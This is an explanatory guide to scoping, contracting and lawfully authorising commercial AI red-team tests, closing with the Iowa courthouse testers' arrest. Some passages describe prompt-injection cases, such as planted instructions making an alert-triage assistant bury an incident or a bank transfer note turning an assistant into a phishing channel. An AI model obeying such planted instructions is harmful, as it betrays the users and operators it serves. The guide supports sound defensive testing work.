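# Scoping and Declining Commercial AI Red-Team Engagements

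## What an AI red-team engagement involves and who the parties are

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures before a hostile user does. In a commercial engagement, an outside firm or person (the tester) does this for a fee under a contract with the organisation that wants the results (the client). The tester may write hostile prompts, hide instructions in documents the system will later read, or try to make a system that can take actions take the wrong ones. At the end, the tester gives the client a report on what failed and under what conditions, usually with advice on how to fix it.

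AI red-teaming is a young trade, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that practices vary widely and few standards exist. Many buyers still cannot tell a firm that can test a working system from one that runs a packaged set of prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. In February 2026 OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, issued a buyer's guide, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. In August CREST, a nonprofit that accredits security firms, launched an accreditation for firms that test AI systems. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that applicants must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing or apply for both together.

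### How it differs from other kinds of testing

An AI red-team engagement most closely resembles a penetration test. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines penetration testing as testing in which evaluators imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. A typical finding is a stolen password or a server under the tester's control. According to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming*, a conventional red team tries to gain access to a system, while an AI red team tries to get a system to act against its own constraints.

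*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) illustrates this with an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant follows them and downgrades a serious incident, so no human analyst hears of it. The assistant has failed at its job, although the attacker stole no credentials and touched no server. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), the tester's own account, describes a similar problem at a real bank, where a €0.02 transfer with instructions in its description field could turn the bank's assistant into a channel for phishing.

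Two practical differences follow for anyone drafting a contract. A model may fail on one attempt and pass on the next, so the evidence is often the rate at which attacks succeed, and the parties have to agree beforehand what counts as a failure. An agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools) can also do damage using access it was legitimately given, so a test may affect a payment system or a mailbox that nobody thought of as the target.

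Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming rather than a separate discipline, because most AI systems are a model inside many layers of ordinary software and attackers target the weakest part. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, likewise places it within established software testing. Opponents respond that AI differs enough to need its own disclosure centres and bounty programmes, and that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. The cybersecurity side has the better case on preparation, at least. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, in which none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when the parties settle scope and permission. Published papers are an imperfect guide to commercial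 practice, but a tester who learned from the AI papers would not have learned about this stage.

In-house testing raises fewer of these questions, since employees already work under the client's authority and with its access, but its coverage is weaker. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports complaints that in-house teams are not sufficiently blinded, favour the developer's categories of harm over those users might name, and lack diversity. Outsiders can bring a fresh view, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that giving them access to the organisation's systems adds risk, and advise clients to vet them and ask them to bear some of that risk. Outside testers can also be constrained in what they explore. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), one participant whose team worked from an assigned list of keywords said that its discussions never went beyond the list.

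An unpaid independent researcher has no client. They choose the target, sign no agreement with its owner, and rely on the provider's published rules for permission. Sinha and colleagues note that these rules often do not protect good-faith security research. A paid tester is better protected, but a contract binds only the organisations that sign it, and an AI system usually involves several others.

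### The parties, in an invented example

In this invented case, a bank offers a testing firm $120,000 for a four-week test of its customer-service agent. The agent runs on a third-party model in a public cloud. It reads customers' account data and can issue refunds of up to $200 without staff approval. The bank has reason to want the test because US and European banking regulators are scrutinising AI agents, as *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports.

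| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The bank | The contract and the fee |
| Sponsor | The manager at the bank who commissioned the test | The request, and perhaps the budget |
| Deployer | The bank | The agent's instructions, settings and permissions |
| Model provider | The company that supplies the model | The model and the terms for its use |
| Cloud host | The public cloud company | The machines, which other customers may share |
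| Owners of connected tools | The bank, its suppliers, or both | The account records and the refund system |
| End users | The bank's customers | No part of the system, though the data and some of the money are theirs |

The sponsor, the manager who buys the test, is easily mistaken for the bank itself, but the two are separate parties. The sponsor may have the budget for a test but lack the power to authorise an attack on the account database, because another department may run that database.

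The remaining rows are harder because a single hostile message to the agent passes through the cloud host's machines to the provider's model, and may result in a call to the refund system. The bank can consent only for what it owns. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a guide written by practitioners, states that clients "do not speak for their third party providers", so its *Pre-engagement Interactions* section tells testers to obtain separate permission for hosted systems. It also tells them to verify that the client owns each target, since a machine on the client's list may belong to a hospital or a government agency.

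The list of owners depends on how the client obtained its model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) includes an early scoping question about whether the client reaches the model through a provider's interface, hosts an open model itself, or has trained or fine-tuned one. If the client uses a provider's interface, the provider secures that interface and its own network, while the client is responsible for its access keys and for how its application handles the output. A client that hosts the model is responsible for protecting it from unauthorised access, and one that has trained or fine-tuned a model should have testers examine the training data too. CREST's new standard is a useful checklist for the rest. As Tarre describes it, the scope covers prompts, data sources, memory, tools, plugins, interfaces to other software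 and any downstream system that the output affects. The tester can write the owner's name beside each item.

Testers can also add a party without meaning to. CSET examined 18 tools for running tests and found that more than half used an AI model to judge the target's answers. If another company hosts that model, transcripts containing the bank's account data may go to a provider the bank has never dealt with. Help Net Security reports that the OWASP buyer's guide advises clients to ask whether third-party model providers receive their data.

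### The contract papers

Six papers usually govern an engagement. Firms combine them and rename them, but the functions stay distinct.

The parties sign a **non-disclosure agreement** first, because the tester cannot scope the work without learning how the system is built. PTES recommends signing one before any detailed scoping discussion that happens before the main contract. The agreement protects the client's confidential information, and its wording can later restrict what the tester may publish.

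A **master services agreement** holds the general terms for all work between the two firms, such as payment, ownership of the results, disputes, and a cap on what either side must pay if something goes wrong. A **statement of work** under that agreement sets the tasks, deliverables, dates and price of one job. If the bank asks the tester in week three to test a second agent, a tester following PTES would wait for a new signed statement of work, partly to protect the fee and partly because informal requests leave no clear record of who agreed to what.

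The **rules of engagement** specify the targets, the permitted and forbidden techniques, the hours, the contacts and the conditions for stopping. PTES separates these rules, which cover how the tester will test, from the scope, which covers what the tester will test.

An **authorisation letter** is a short signed statement that named testers may test named systems. PTES calls its version the Permission to Test and allows no testing until the customer has signed it. The letter gives permission, which a statement of work may not do. A statement of work can oblige the tester to attack a refund system by a certain date even if nobody entitled to permit the attack has done so.

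Last, a **data-processing agreement** sets out what personal data the tester may handle on the client's behalf, for what purpose, and how the tester must protect and delete it. EU law requires such a contract when one organisation processes personal data for another. The bank's agent reads account records, so customers' details could appear in the tester's logs on the first day.

Much of this apparatus predates modern AI. In September 2008, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued Special Publication 800-115, a guide by Scarfone and colleagues, for federal agencies, though others were free to adopt it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that every assessment have a written plan covering its scope, who may conduct it, its logistics, how sensitive data will be handled, and what happens in an incident. Rules of engagement contain the same information and also authorise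 acts that the organisation normally prohibits, such as attacks meant to compromise its systems. The guide's template for these rules includes sections on purpose, personnel, incident handling, targets and reporting, and ends with a signature page that at least the test team leader and the organisation's senior management should sign. The guide also suggests a one- or two-page memorandum for testers to show to users and system owners, a close precursor to the authorisation letter.

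The 2008 guide also covers systems with several owners. If part of the client's system sits on someone else's network, the owner of that network "usually must also consent in writing" to the plan. Scarfone and colleagues treat systems shared by several organisations similarly. In these cases, external testers also have a duty to make sure that the client has obtained proper authority.

The guide lacks a way to describe an AI target. It identifies systems mainly by IP address, which doesn't show which version of a model is running or whether the agent's refund tool is switched on. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, proposes adding entries that include the model version and date of access, the system instructions where known, the guardrails, connected tools, retrieval sources, memory and user role, and the testers' level of access. It also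 recommends that the rules name the systems and data that are out of bounds, so that testers don't have to guess whether they may touch a live service or a third party's tool.

Some commercial rules put every asset in scope unless the client lists it as excluded, as Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* does. That may suit a company's internal network, most of which the company owns. It would be a poor choice for the bank's agent, because a supplier's system that the bank forgot to exclude would become a target. Listing what is permitted is safer. Praetorian's rule for certain riskier actions carries over well. The tester must ask again before taking them and get approval from someone with authority to decide on that particular action.

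### The order of the checks

The tester can sensibly accept or decline an engagement only after working through several questions in order. The tester first establishes the purpose of the test and who must act on its results, since these determine which systems matter. The tester then checks whether the client can lawfully authorise an attack on those systems, and whether everyone else who owns a part of them has given permission. After that, the tester considers what the test might produce or expose, including illegal material and personal data, and whether the client can offer adequate access and a safe place to work. Finally, the tester considers liability and insurance, then independence and the right to publish.

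Authority comes before price because it must be in place before work starts, and no higher fee can replace it. If the owner of the refund system refuses, the bank cannot get around the refusal by offering $150,000.

Price also depends on the answer. PTES gives the example of a customer who pays $100,000 to have 100 IP addresses tested, or $1,000 each. That rate would be absurd for one business-critical application, even though it is also a single address. The bank's offer works out at $30,000 a week for a test that includes refunds. Without the refund system, the job is smaller and omits the only part of the agent that pays out money. A firm that has agreed a fee and booked its staff also has a commercial incentive to read a vague email as consent.

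Scoping does not always come before the contract. The Bank of England's guide to security tests of financial firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, puts scoping before procurement. PTES keeps costs out of the scoping meeting, but notes that the meeting often takes place after the parties sign a contract, and that a rough estimate comes even earlier. An early estimate does little harm if both sides treat it as a budget. If the client insists on signing first, the contract can make both the start of work and the tester's duty to perform it conditional on written permission from each owner.

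## Agreeing the purpose of the test with the people who must act on it

A tester has to know what a test is for before listing the systems to attack. CSET illustrates this with a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. A bank worried about burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about a con artist who talks an employee into opening the vault gives it personnel files. If the equipment doesn't match the worry, the team may fail to get in and leave the bank with a false sense of security. For an AI system, the equivalent choice is the threat model, which describes the system, who might misuse it, how, and what harm would follow. The threat model determines which tests are in bounds and which outputs count as failures.

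*Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, likewise recommends that evaluators specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. In its example, one business may want a hiring model to avoid missing strong candidates and another may want it to filter out weak ones, so the same model could suit the first and fail the second. The guidance covers automated tests and excludes red teaming, but the advice matters at least as much to red teamers, who often decide what to try as they go.

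### The intake interview

The tester can use the first conversation with a client to work through five questions. If the answer to a question is a person, the tester should get a name and check with that person, because the sponsor may be guessing.

1. What decision will the test inform, and when will someone make it? A client who only wants "to know how secure it is" has not named a decision yet. The date matters because late findings are expensive to act on. Among the practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release.
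2. Who will read the report? Engineers need the steps to reproduce an attack, and executives need to know what it could cost. If the client plans to show the report to customers or a regulator, the tester should find out now, since those readers may take it for a certificate.
3. Who can fix what the tester finds? Often it is someone outside the AI team. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, and recommend layers of defence around the model. The remedy for a manipulated refund may be a lower limit in the refund system, which only the department running that system can set.
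4. Who can stop a launch? If the only person with that power has already promised a launch date, the tester should ask who is senior to them.
5. What result would change the plan? The tester can ask for one result that would delay the launch and one that would let it go ahead. A client who can't name either has probably made the decision already. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, suggest an easier way in, which is to ask what the system must never be allowed to do.

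The last question is worth asking each person separately, because in a joint meeting people may defer to the most senior person. The tester then writes up the answers and sends them to everyone named, asking each to confirm or correct their part in writing.

### What each department wants, and what happens when only one has agreed

People in the same company can all support a test and expect different things from it.

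| Staff | What they usually want | How that can distort the test |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Serious flaws, found early | More findings than anyone has time to fix |
| Product | A launch on schedule | Pressure to narrow the scope or soften the report |
| Legal | Control over what the company puts in writing | A report too vague for engineers to use |
| Compliance | Evidence that the company met a rule | Tests of only what the rule mentions |
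| Safety | No harm to users, including harm that breaks no rule | Aims too broad to test in the time available |

Some real tests closely match the compliance row. One expert who took part in *Organization Matters* tested a government chatbot by checking whether it would repeat any of four to five thousand restricted terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst. A test commissioned for compliance could meet its goal and still miss most of what might hurt a customer.

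Two outside testers in the same study described what can happen when the people affected by a test haven't agreed to it. One recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. The other was testing weather-prediction software when his team reached the system's back end, paused its sensors and generated fake disaster warnings. Leaders at first thought the warnings might make good social media promotion, but then grew furious and ordered the team to stop. The tester said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. These are two people's recollections from a study of 17 practitioners in China, so they can't show how common such pressure is. But both men were in a commercial tester's position, and both met objections only after the attacks had started, when agreement was hardest to get.

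Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks the fixes. They don't expect a company to fix everything, so the tester also needs to know who at the company has the authority to accept the remaining risks.

### Duties on both sides

Sinha and colleagues argue that client and tester are responsible to each other. The client should define the scope, the outcomes it wants and the attackers it is worried about. It should also give good-faith testers reasonable legal protection and let them publish vulnerabilities after a grace period. The tester should help write the rules of engagement, stay within them, put the client's goals first and report its findings under the agreed policy. The two sides should agree in advance who will coordinate disclosure to anyone else affected.

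They say that AI red teams, unlike cyber red teams, lack this kind of accountability and seldom work from a detailed threat model. Without one, they may spend days getting a chatbot to produce text that anyone could find with a web search. Their open-source tools are also immature, consisting largely of research code that developers often don't maintain.

Sinha and colleagues' main example of poor accountability concerns disclosure between companies. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. The example applies less directly to a contract between a tester and a client. Sinha and colleagues say the client should work with the tester to develop and implement fixes, but their table of mutual responsibilities omits this. A tester who copies that table into a contract should add a line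 on who will make the fixes and by when.

### Who should know about a covert test

Some tests also measure whether staff notice an attack, so the client doesn't tell them about the test. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires this secrecy in threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack the live systems of important financial firms. Its reason is that security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which changes the outcome.

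Staff may respond to a covert test as if the attack were real. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), written for the European framework behind these tests, gives examples of escalation getting out of control, in which defenders shut down critical servers or someone reports the incident to the supervisor or the police. In a test of the bank's agent, a fraud team that noticed a run of odd refunds might freeze customers' accounts.

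For this reason a small group inside the client knows about the test and manages it. The ECB calls this group the control team and advises keeping it as small as possible and independent of both the testers and the defenders. Staff from an outside supplier can join if the test involves that supplier's systems. The person leading the group needs a mandate for full control of the testing process, direct access to senior management and a backup who is always available. A senior executive, such as the chief operating officer, usually belongs to the group too, so that the lead can escalate a problem without revealing the test. If the response gets out of hand, the lead needs to be able to pause the test without first explaining it to several layers of management.

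The same power could also be used to stop a test that is going badly for the defenders, as the leaders did in the weather case. The European Commission allows the lead to suspend a test only in exceptional circumstances that put data, assets or critical operations at risk. A commercial tester can put a similar limit in the rules of engagement.

Most tests of an AI agent don't need this secrecy. If the client wants to find flaws in the agent, telling the security staff has little downside and makes accidents less likely. The bank in the invented example is such a client. Its four-week test also couldn't count as a threat-led penetration test under the EU rules, which require at least 12 weeks of active attack. A compliance officer hoping to use it for that purpose should learn this at the first meeting.

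### Using the OWASP buyer's guide in reverse

OWASP wrote its buyer's guide to steer clients away from vendors that offer only jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. According to Help Net Security, the guide advises buyers to look for reproducible attacks spanning several messages, custom tests that produce new findings, and reports that explain what a technical failure would mean for the business. A person should verify every high-severity finding. For agents, buyers should expect measurements such as the rate of unsafe tool calls, and a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) for destructive actions.

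The warning signs include stock jailbreak libraries presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and scores with no explanation of how the vendor calculated them. A vendor testing an agent misses the most important risks if it examines only what the model writes and not what it does with its tools.

In *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling" v1.0* (2026), usd objects that the guide's division into simple and advanced systems is too broad, since a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. It also objects that the guide puts too much emphasis on automated tools. usd has an interest in the second objection because it sells tests by human experts, but the first is sound. The bank's agent, for example, can pay out money even if the bank calls it a chatbot.

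A tester can apply the same warning signs to the client. If a client asks for something the guide tells buyers to distrust, the client and the tester probably have different purposes in mind.

| Client's request | Likely mismatch | What the tester can offer |
|---|---|---|
| "Run your standard prompts and confirm that it's secure" | The client wants proof that the prompts can't give | The prompts as a routine check, under that name, or a custom test |
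| "Just test what it says and leave out the refunds" | The most costly failure is outside the test | Refund tests in a sandbox, or a report whose title states the exclusion |
| "Give us one score for the board" | The number will hide how serious each failure is | Success rates for each attack, with the method explained |
| "Cover everything by Friday" | The client expects complete coverage | A minimum list of tests and a list of what remains untested |

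The first request is the most likely to cause trouble. A packaged prompt set has its own fixed threat model, as CSET notes, and may miss attacks that develop over several turns. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* warns that an agent's resistance to single messages doesn't predict its resistance over a long conversation. Packaged prompts are still useful for checking whether an update has brought back an old flaw, but they don't suit a client who intends to present the results as proof of security.

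### Writing the bank's purpose statement

Suppose the bank has not yet launched its agent. Its security chief is sponsoring the test and wants the tester to find flaws. The head of product wants a clean report before launch. When the tester asks who will fix any flaws, each names the other's department.

If the test went ahead on that basis, the tester might show that a hidden instruction can trigger refunds. The security chief would call the test a success, and the head of product would dispute the finding because it threatens the launch. Nobody would have been assigned to change the refund system. The tester therefore asks the chief operating officer, who is senior to both, to approve a statement like this one:

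> This test will help the chief operating officer decide by 30 June whether to launch the customer-service agent, and whether it may issue refunds without staff approval. The bank will not accept an agent that reveals a customer's data to someone else or pays a refund that the bank's rules forbid. If the tester shows that the agent can reveal the data, the bank will delay the launch until a fix passes a retest. If the tester shows that it can pay a forbidden refund, the bank may launch on time with staff approving every refund. The head of product will fix the agent's instructions and permissions, the head of payments will fix the refund system, and the head of customer records will fix access to account data. The person responsible for any other serious finding will fix it or ask the chief operating officer to accept the risk in writing. The bank will accept the tester's work once the tester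 has run each of 12 agreed attacks 300 times on the agreed version and spent at least five days on attacks of its own choosing. A person must have checked every serious finding, and the report must include logs that let the bank replay each one and a list of what the tester did not test. These conditions apply however many flaws the tester finds, even if it finds none.

The head of product gives up the promise of a clean report and gets a launch date that can hold even if the refund tests go badly. The security chief gets a serious attempt to break the agent and named people to act on the results. The European Commission requires financial firms to name those responsible for each fix after a threat-led test. The bank names them before the test, when nobody yet knows whose system will look worst.

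The acceptance criteria describe the tester's work, so the tester has no reason to hide or exaggerate a flaw to get the report accepted. They also keep payment from depending on the result, which helps keep the tester independent. The tester gets the five days of free choice because a fixed list can limit what testers look for. The list of untested areas follows the OWASP AI Exchange, which treats gaps in coverage as findings.

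Even after 300 runs, a clean report gives the bank limited assurance. If an attack fails in all 300 independent runs, the bank can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 1%. With 50 runs, the limit would be about 6%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker would still collect a refund of up to $200 about once in every 100 attempts, and a script can make 100 attempts quickly. The calculation also applies only to that attack on that version of the agent, and a different attack might work on the first attempt.

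If the head of payments refuses to sign, the bank has learned, before spending $120,000, that nobody would fix a flaw in its refund system. It can find another owner or launch the agent without automatic refunds. If it will do neither and still wants the report to support the launch, the tester has reason to consider declining.

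## Whether the client can lawfully authorise the test

A signed purpose statement shows that the bank's managers want the test, but not that they are entitled to permit it. Computer-misuse laws generally punish access that lacks authorisation, so whether a hostile message is an offence can depend on who agreed to it. The people who send it may themselves be prosecuted, even if they work for a respectable firm and have a contract.

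### Authorisation in US law

The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. A person commits an offence under it by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information from a "protected computer". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means any computer connected to the internet. It can include a computer abroad if its use affects US commerce. Attempts are also offences, so a tester whose attack fails can still be liable.

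A first offence of this kind carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A tester charging $120,000 would find it hard to deny acting for financial gain.

Permission to enter a system doesn't include permission to change it. The CFAA separately makes it an offence to knowingly send a program, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. If a tester's hidden instruction makes the bank's agent write false refunds into the payment records, the tester needs consent to the false entries as well as to the access.

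Victims can also sue, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Those losses include the cost of responding to the incident, assessing the damage and restoring the system. A supplier that mistook the bank's test for a real intrusion might spend that much on its investigation alone.

The CFAA doesn't define "without authorization" or specify who in an organisation can give authorisation. It does define exceeding authorised access, and the Supreme Court interpreted that definition in *Van Buren v. United States*, decided by six votes to three on 3 June 2021. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from files, folders, databases or other areas that are off-limits to them. Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched for a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only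 for law enforcement. The Court ruled in his favour because he had access to the database, even though he misused it. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett's description of the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry".

ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that the Court did not decide whether a gate has to be a technical barrier, such as a password. EFF, a digital-rights group, finds the footnote on this point odd, because most of the opinion seems to require defeating a technical barrier. A cautious tester will assume that a written exclusion in the rules of engagement can also be a gate.

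AI agents make the question harder. Suppose a tester logs in as a customer and persuades the bank's agent to fetch a stranger's account record. The tester hasn't stolen a password, and the agent was entitled to read the record. A prosecutor could argue that the record was off-limits to the tester, and a defence lawyer could answer that the bank's system hadn't blocked access to it. The tester can avoid this dispute by getting written permission for that specific attack.

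### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who work in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify.

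The policy guides only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can still bring charges under their own computer-crime laws, companies can sue under the CFAA, and foreign authorities can ignore the policy. The department can also change it without going to Congress.

The policy's focus on security is a further problem for AI work. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out, researchers also test AI for discrimination, inaccuracy and toxic output, and existing protections may not cover tests whose purpose isn't security. If the bank wanted to test whether its agent treats customers with foreign names worse, the policy might not apply. A commercial tester should therefore rely on the owner's consent and treat the policy as a last resort.

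### The UK and other countries

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is clearer about who can consent. Under section 17, a person's access to a program or data is unauthorised if they are not entitled to control that kind of access and have no consent from someone who is. For acts that might impair a computer, such as flooding it with traffic, consent must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may go ahead. A product manager who uses the bank's agent every day may not be entitled to give either kind of consent.

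British courts have read consent narrowly. In *Allison* (1999), the House of Lords held that permission to view some accounts at American Express did not extend to other accounts of the same kind. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. The High Court held that a company which accepts ordinary email does not consent to mass emails meant to disrupt its system. A bank that invites the public to chat with its agent has probably not agreed to thousands of hostile messages either.

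The main offences require prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the act was unauthorised. An authorisation letter is evidence of what the tester believed, so it has some value even if the person who signed it lacked authority. That evidence is much weaker if someone had already told the tester that another department or company runs the system.

The Act has no defence for good-faith security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. His statement did not change the law, and testers should check whether Parliament has done so since. A new defence would mainly help independent researchers. A paid tester would still want consent, because a defence can be used only after an accusation.

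The rules vary by country. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who test systems without the owner's consent if they meet certain conditions, including reporting promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority. Portugal introduced its own protection in 2025. A tester in Brussels who attacks a server in Virginia for a London bank may have to comply with Belgian, US and UK law, and a safe harbour in one of those countries is not a defence in the others.

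### Copyright law and jailbreaks

In the US, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. AI researchers worried that a jailbreak might violate this rule, since a model's guardrails restrict what users can get from it. They asked for an exemption for research into AI trustworthiness, including tests for bias and other harmful output.

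In 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who decides on exemptions with advice from the Copyright Office, refused. The reasons were better for testers than the refusal itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose Hacking Policy Council had asked for a clarification, reports that the Office did not consider three common techniques to be violations of section 1201:

- using prompt injection or jailbreak prompts to get past a system's guardrails
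- opening a new account after the provider has banned or suspended the old one
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests

The Office's reading covers only section 1201, and a court could disagree with it. Opening a new account after a ban may still breach the provider's terms of use, and the CFAA still applies. The Center warns that section 1201 probably still prohibits researchers from breaking encryption or digital rights management for purposes other than security, so a tester who has to decrypt a model's files to examine them for bias should get legal advice first.

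Copyright officials consider exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027. After the 2024 ruling, the Center also reported that the Justice Department was exploring protections under the CFAA for people who disclose flaws in AI systems. Paid testers can already use an exception in section 1201 for security testing authorised by the computer's owner or operator. To use it, they again need to know who the owner is.

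### The Iowa courthouse case

Two testers in Iowa went to jail in 2019 even though they carried a genuine letter from their client. They were testing a building, but the dispute was over who could permit the test, and that question applies equally to software.

The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computer systems and some of its buildings. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the $75,000 contract named the Dallas County Courthouse as a target. Three court administration employees signed an authorisation letter. The client asked Coalfire not to warn local police.

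*Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026) gives the testers' account of what followed, based partly on police video. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn had already entered the Judicial Branch's own building and left a business card, and an employee had congratulated them. Late on 10 September they reached the Dallas County Courthouse and found a door unlocked. They locked it, got in anyway, deliberately set off the alarm and waited for the police.

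The first officer arrived at about 12:31 a.m. The testers showed their identification and the letter, and a sergeant called one of the people who had signed it. By 12:54 a deputy had told the testers they could leave. Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived two minutes later and told them "this isn't the Court's property, it's the County's property". Less than a minute after he started talking to them, he asked an officer to take them into custody.

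The two men spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of burglary and possession of burglar's tools. A magistrate raised each man's bond from $5,000 to $50,000. She later said that nobody had told her the state had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October and dropped them on 30 January 2020, as KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports.

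#### What the parties had agreed

The client and the tester disagreed about the scope of the test. Security Boulevard's *The Beans, Shall We Say, Have Been Spilt* (2019) reprints a statement in which the court administration said that it and Coalfire "had different interpretations of the scope of the agreement". Court officials told state senators that they had not expected anyone to enter a building after hours. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers say that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours.

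The documents supported both sides. One part of the rules of engagement set testing hours of 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". The hours were in Mountain time, although Iowa is on Central time. The rules allowed lockpicking, but the contract prohibited forcing doors open, and the sheriff thought slipping a tool past a latch counted as force.

The contacts listed in the letter may have added to the doubt. KrebsOnSecurity quotes an Ars Technica report that one of them didn't answer and another didn't believe the men had permission for a physical break-in. According to DeMercurio and Wynn, the contact who spoke to the sergeant confirmed their authority. He was more cautious in his written statement, saying he "thought it covered the situation".

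#### Who could permit the entry

A clearer scope would not have settled who controlled the building. The county owned the courthouse and the sheriff provided its security, while the Judicial Branch used part of it rent-free. But a judge had signed a security order for the courthouse in 2008, and in 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court had banned weapons from courtrooms and public areas in courthouses across the state. Both the courts and the county therefore had some claim to control access, and nobody had asked the county for permission to run the test.

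Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) records two missed chances to notice that the Judicial Branch did not control the courthouses. Coalfire drafted the 2019 contract, and Judicial Branch staff did no legal review of it. Someone had also told Coalfire about the lack of control during a 2015 engagement, although the warning may not have been repeated in 2019. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm hadn't known about the split in ownership. A tester returning to a former client should read its own files from earlier engagements before asking for a new signature.

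An outside law firm investigated for the court administration. The Associated Press (2019) reported on 10 October that the firm had found the contract ambiguous and thought it unclear whether the courts' authority extended beyond courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The chief justice responded by banning testers from breaking in or entering after hours. He also required a lawyer to review every testing contract and the court administrator to approve it personally, with input from sheriffs and others.

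The testers sued the county and the sheriff. Kauffman (2023) reports in *Lawsuit over 'authorized' courthouse burglary bounces back to state court* that a federal judge was inclined to agree that the Judicial Branch could control access to courthouses, but found it unclear whether it could do so independently of officials such as the sheriff. The testers therefore couldn't show that they had a clearly established constitutional right not to be arrested, and their remaining claims went back to the state court.

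On 21 January 2026 the county agreed to pay the two men $600,000 to drop the case. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the Judicial Branch could not be held to account in court because the legislature had given it immunity. De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but it ended the lawsuit without a ruling on that point. The sheriff insisted that only he could authorise such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

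#### What a better letter could have done

Better drafting could have fixed the contradictory hours, stated whether the testers could slip a latch, and given the police a way to check the people who signed. The sheriff later testified that he had doubted whether the signatories worked for the state. The testers reply that he raised no such doubt on the videos. Either way, a published switchboard number with someone on duty would have let him check.

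The Judicial Branch alone could not have consented for the county, however it worded the letter. The deputies had read the letter, telephoned a signatory and believed the testers, but the sheriff still ordered the arrest because he thought the state had no right to permit the entry. A letter with every necessary signature can't stop an officer from making a bad arrest, but it makes the charges much harder to sustain.

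McAndrew (2019), in *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement*, said that in hundreds of such engagements a letter and calls from the client had never before failed to secure an immediate release. That record is reassuring about honest mistakes, but it is little guide to what happens when the client's authority is disputed, since most tests never raise that issue.

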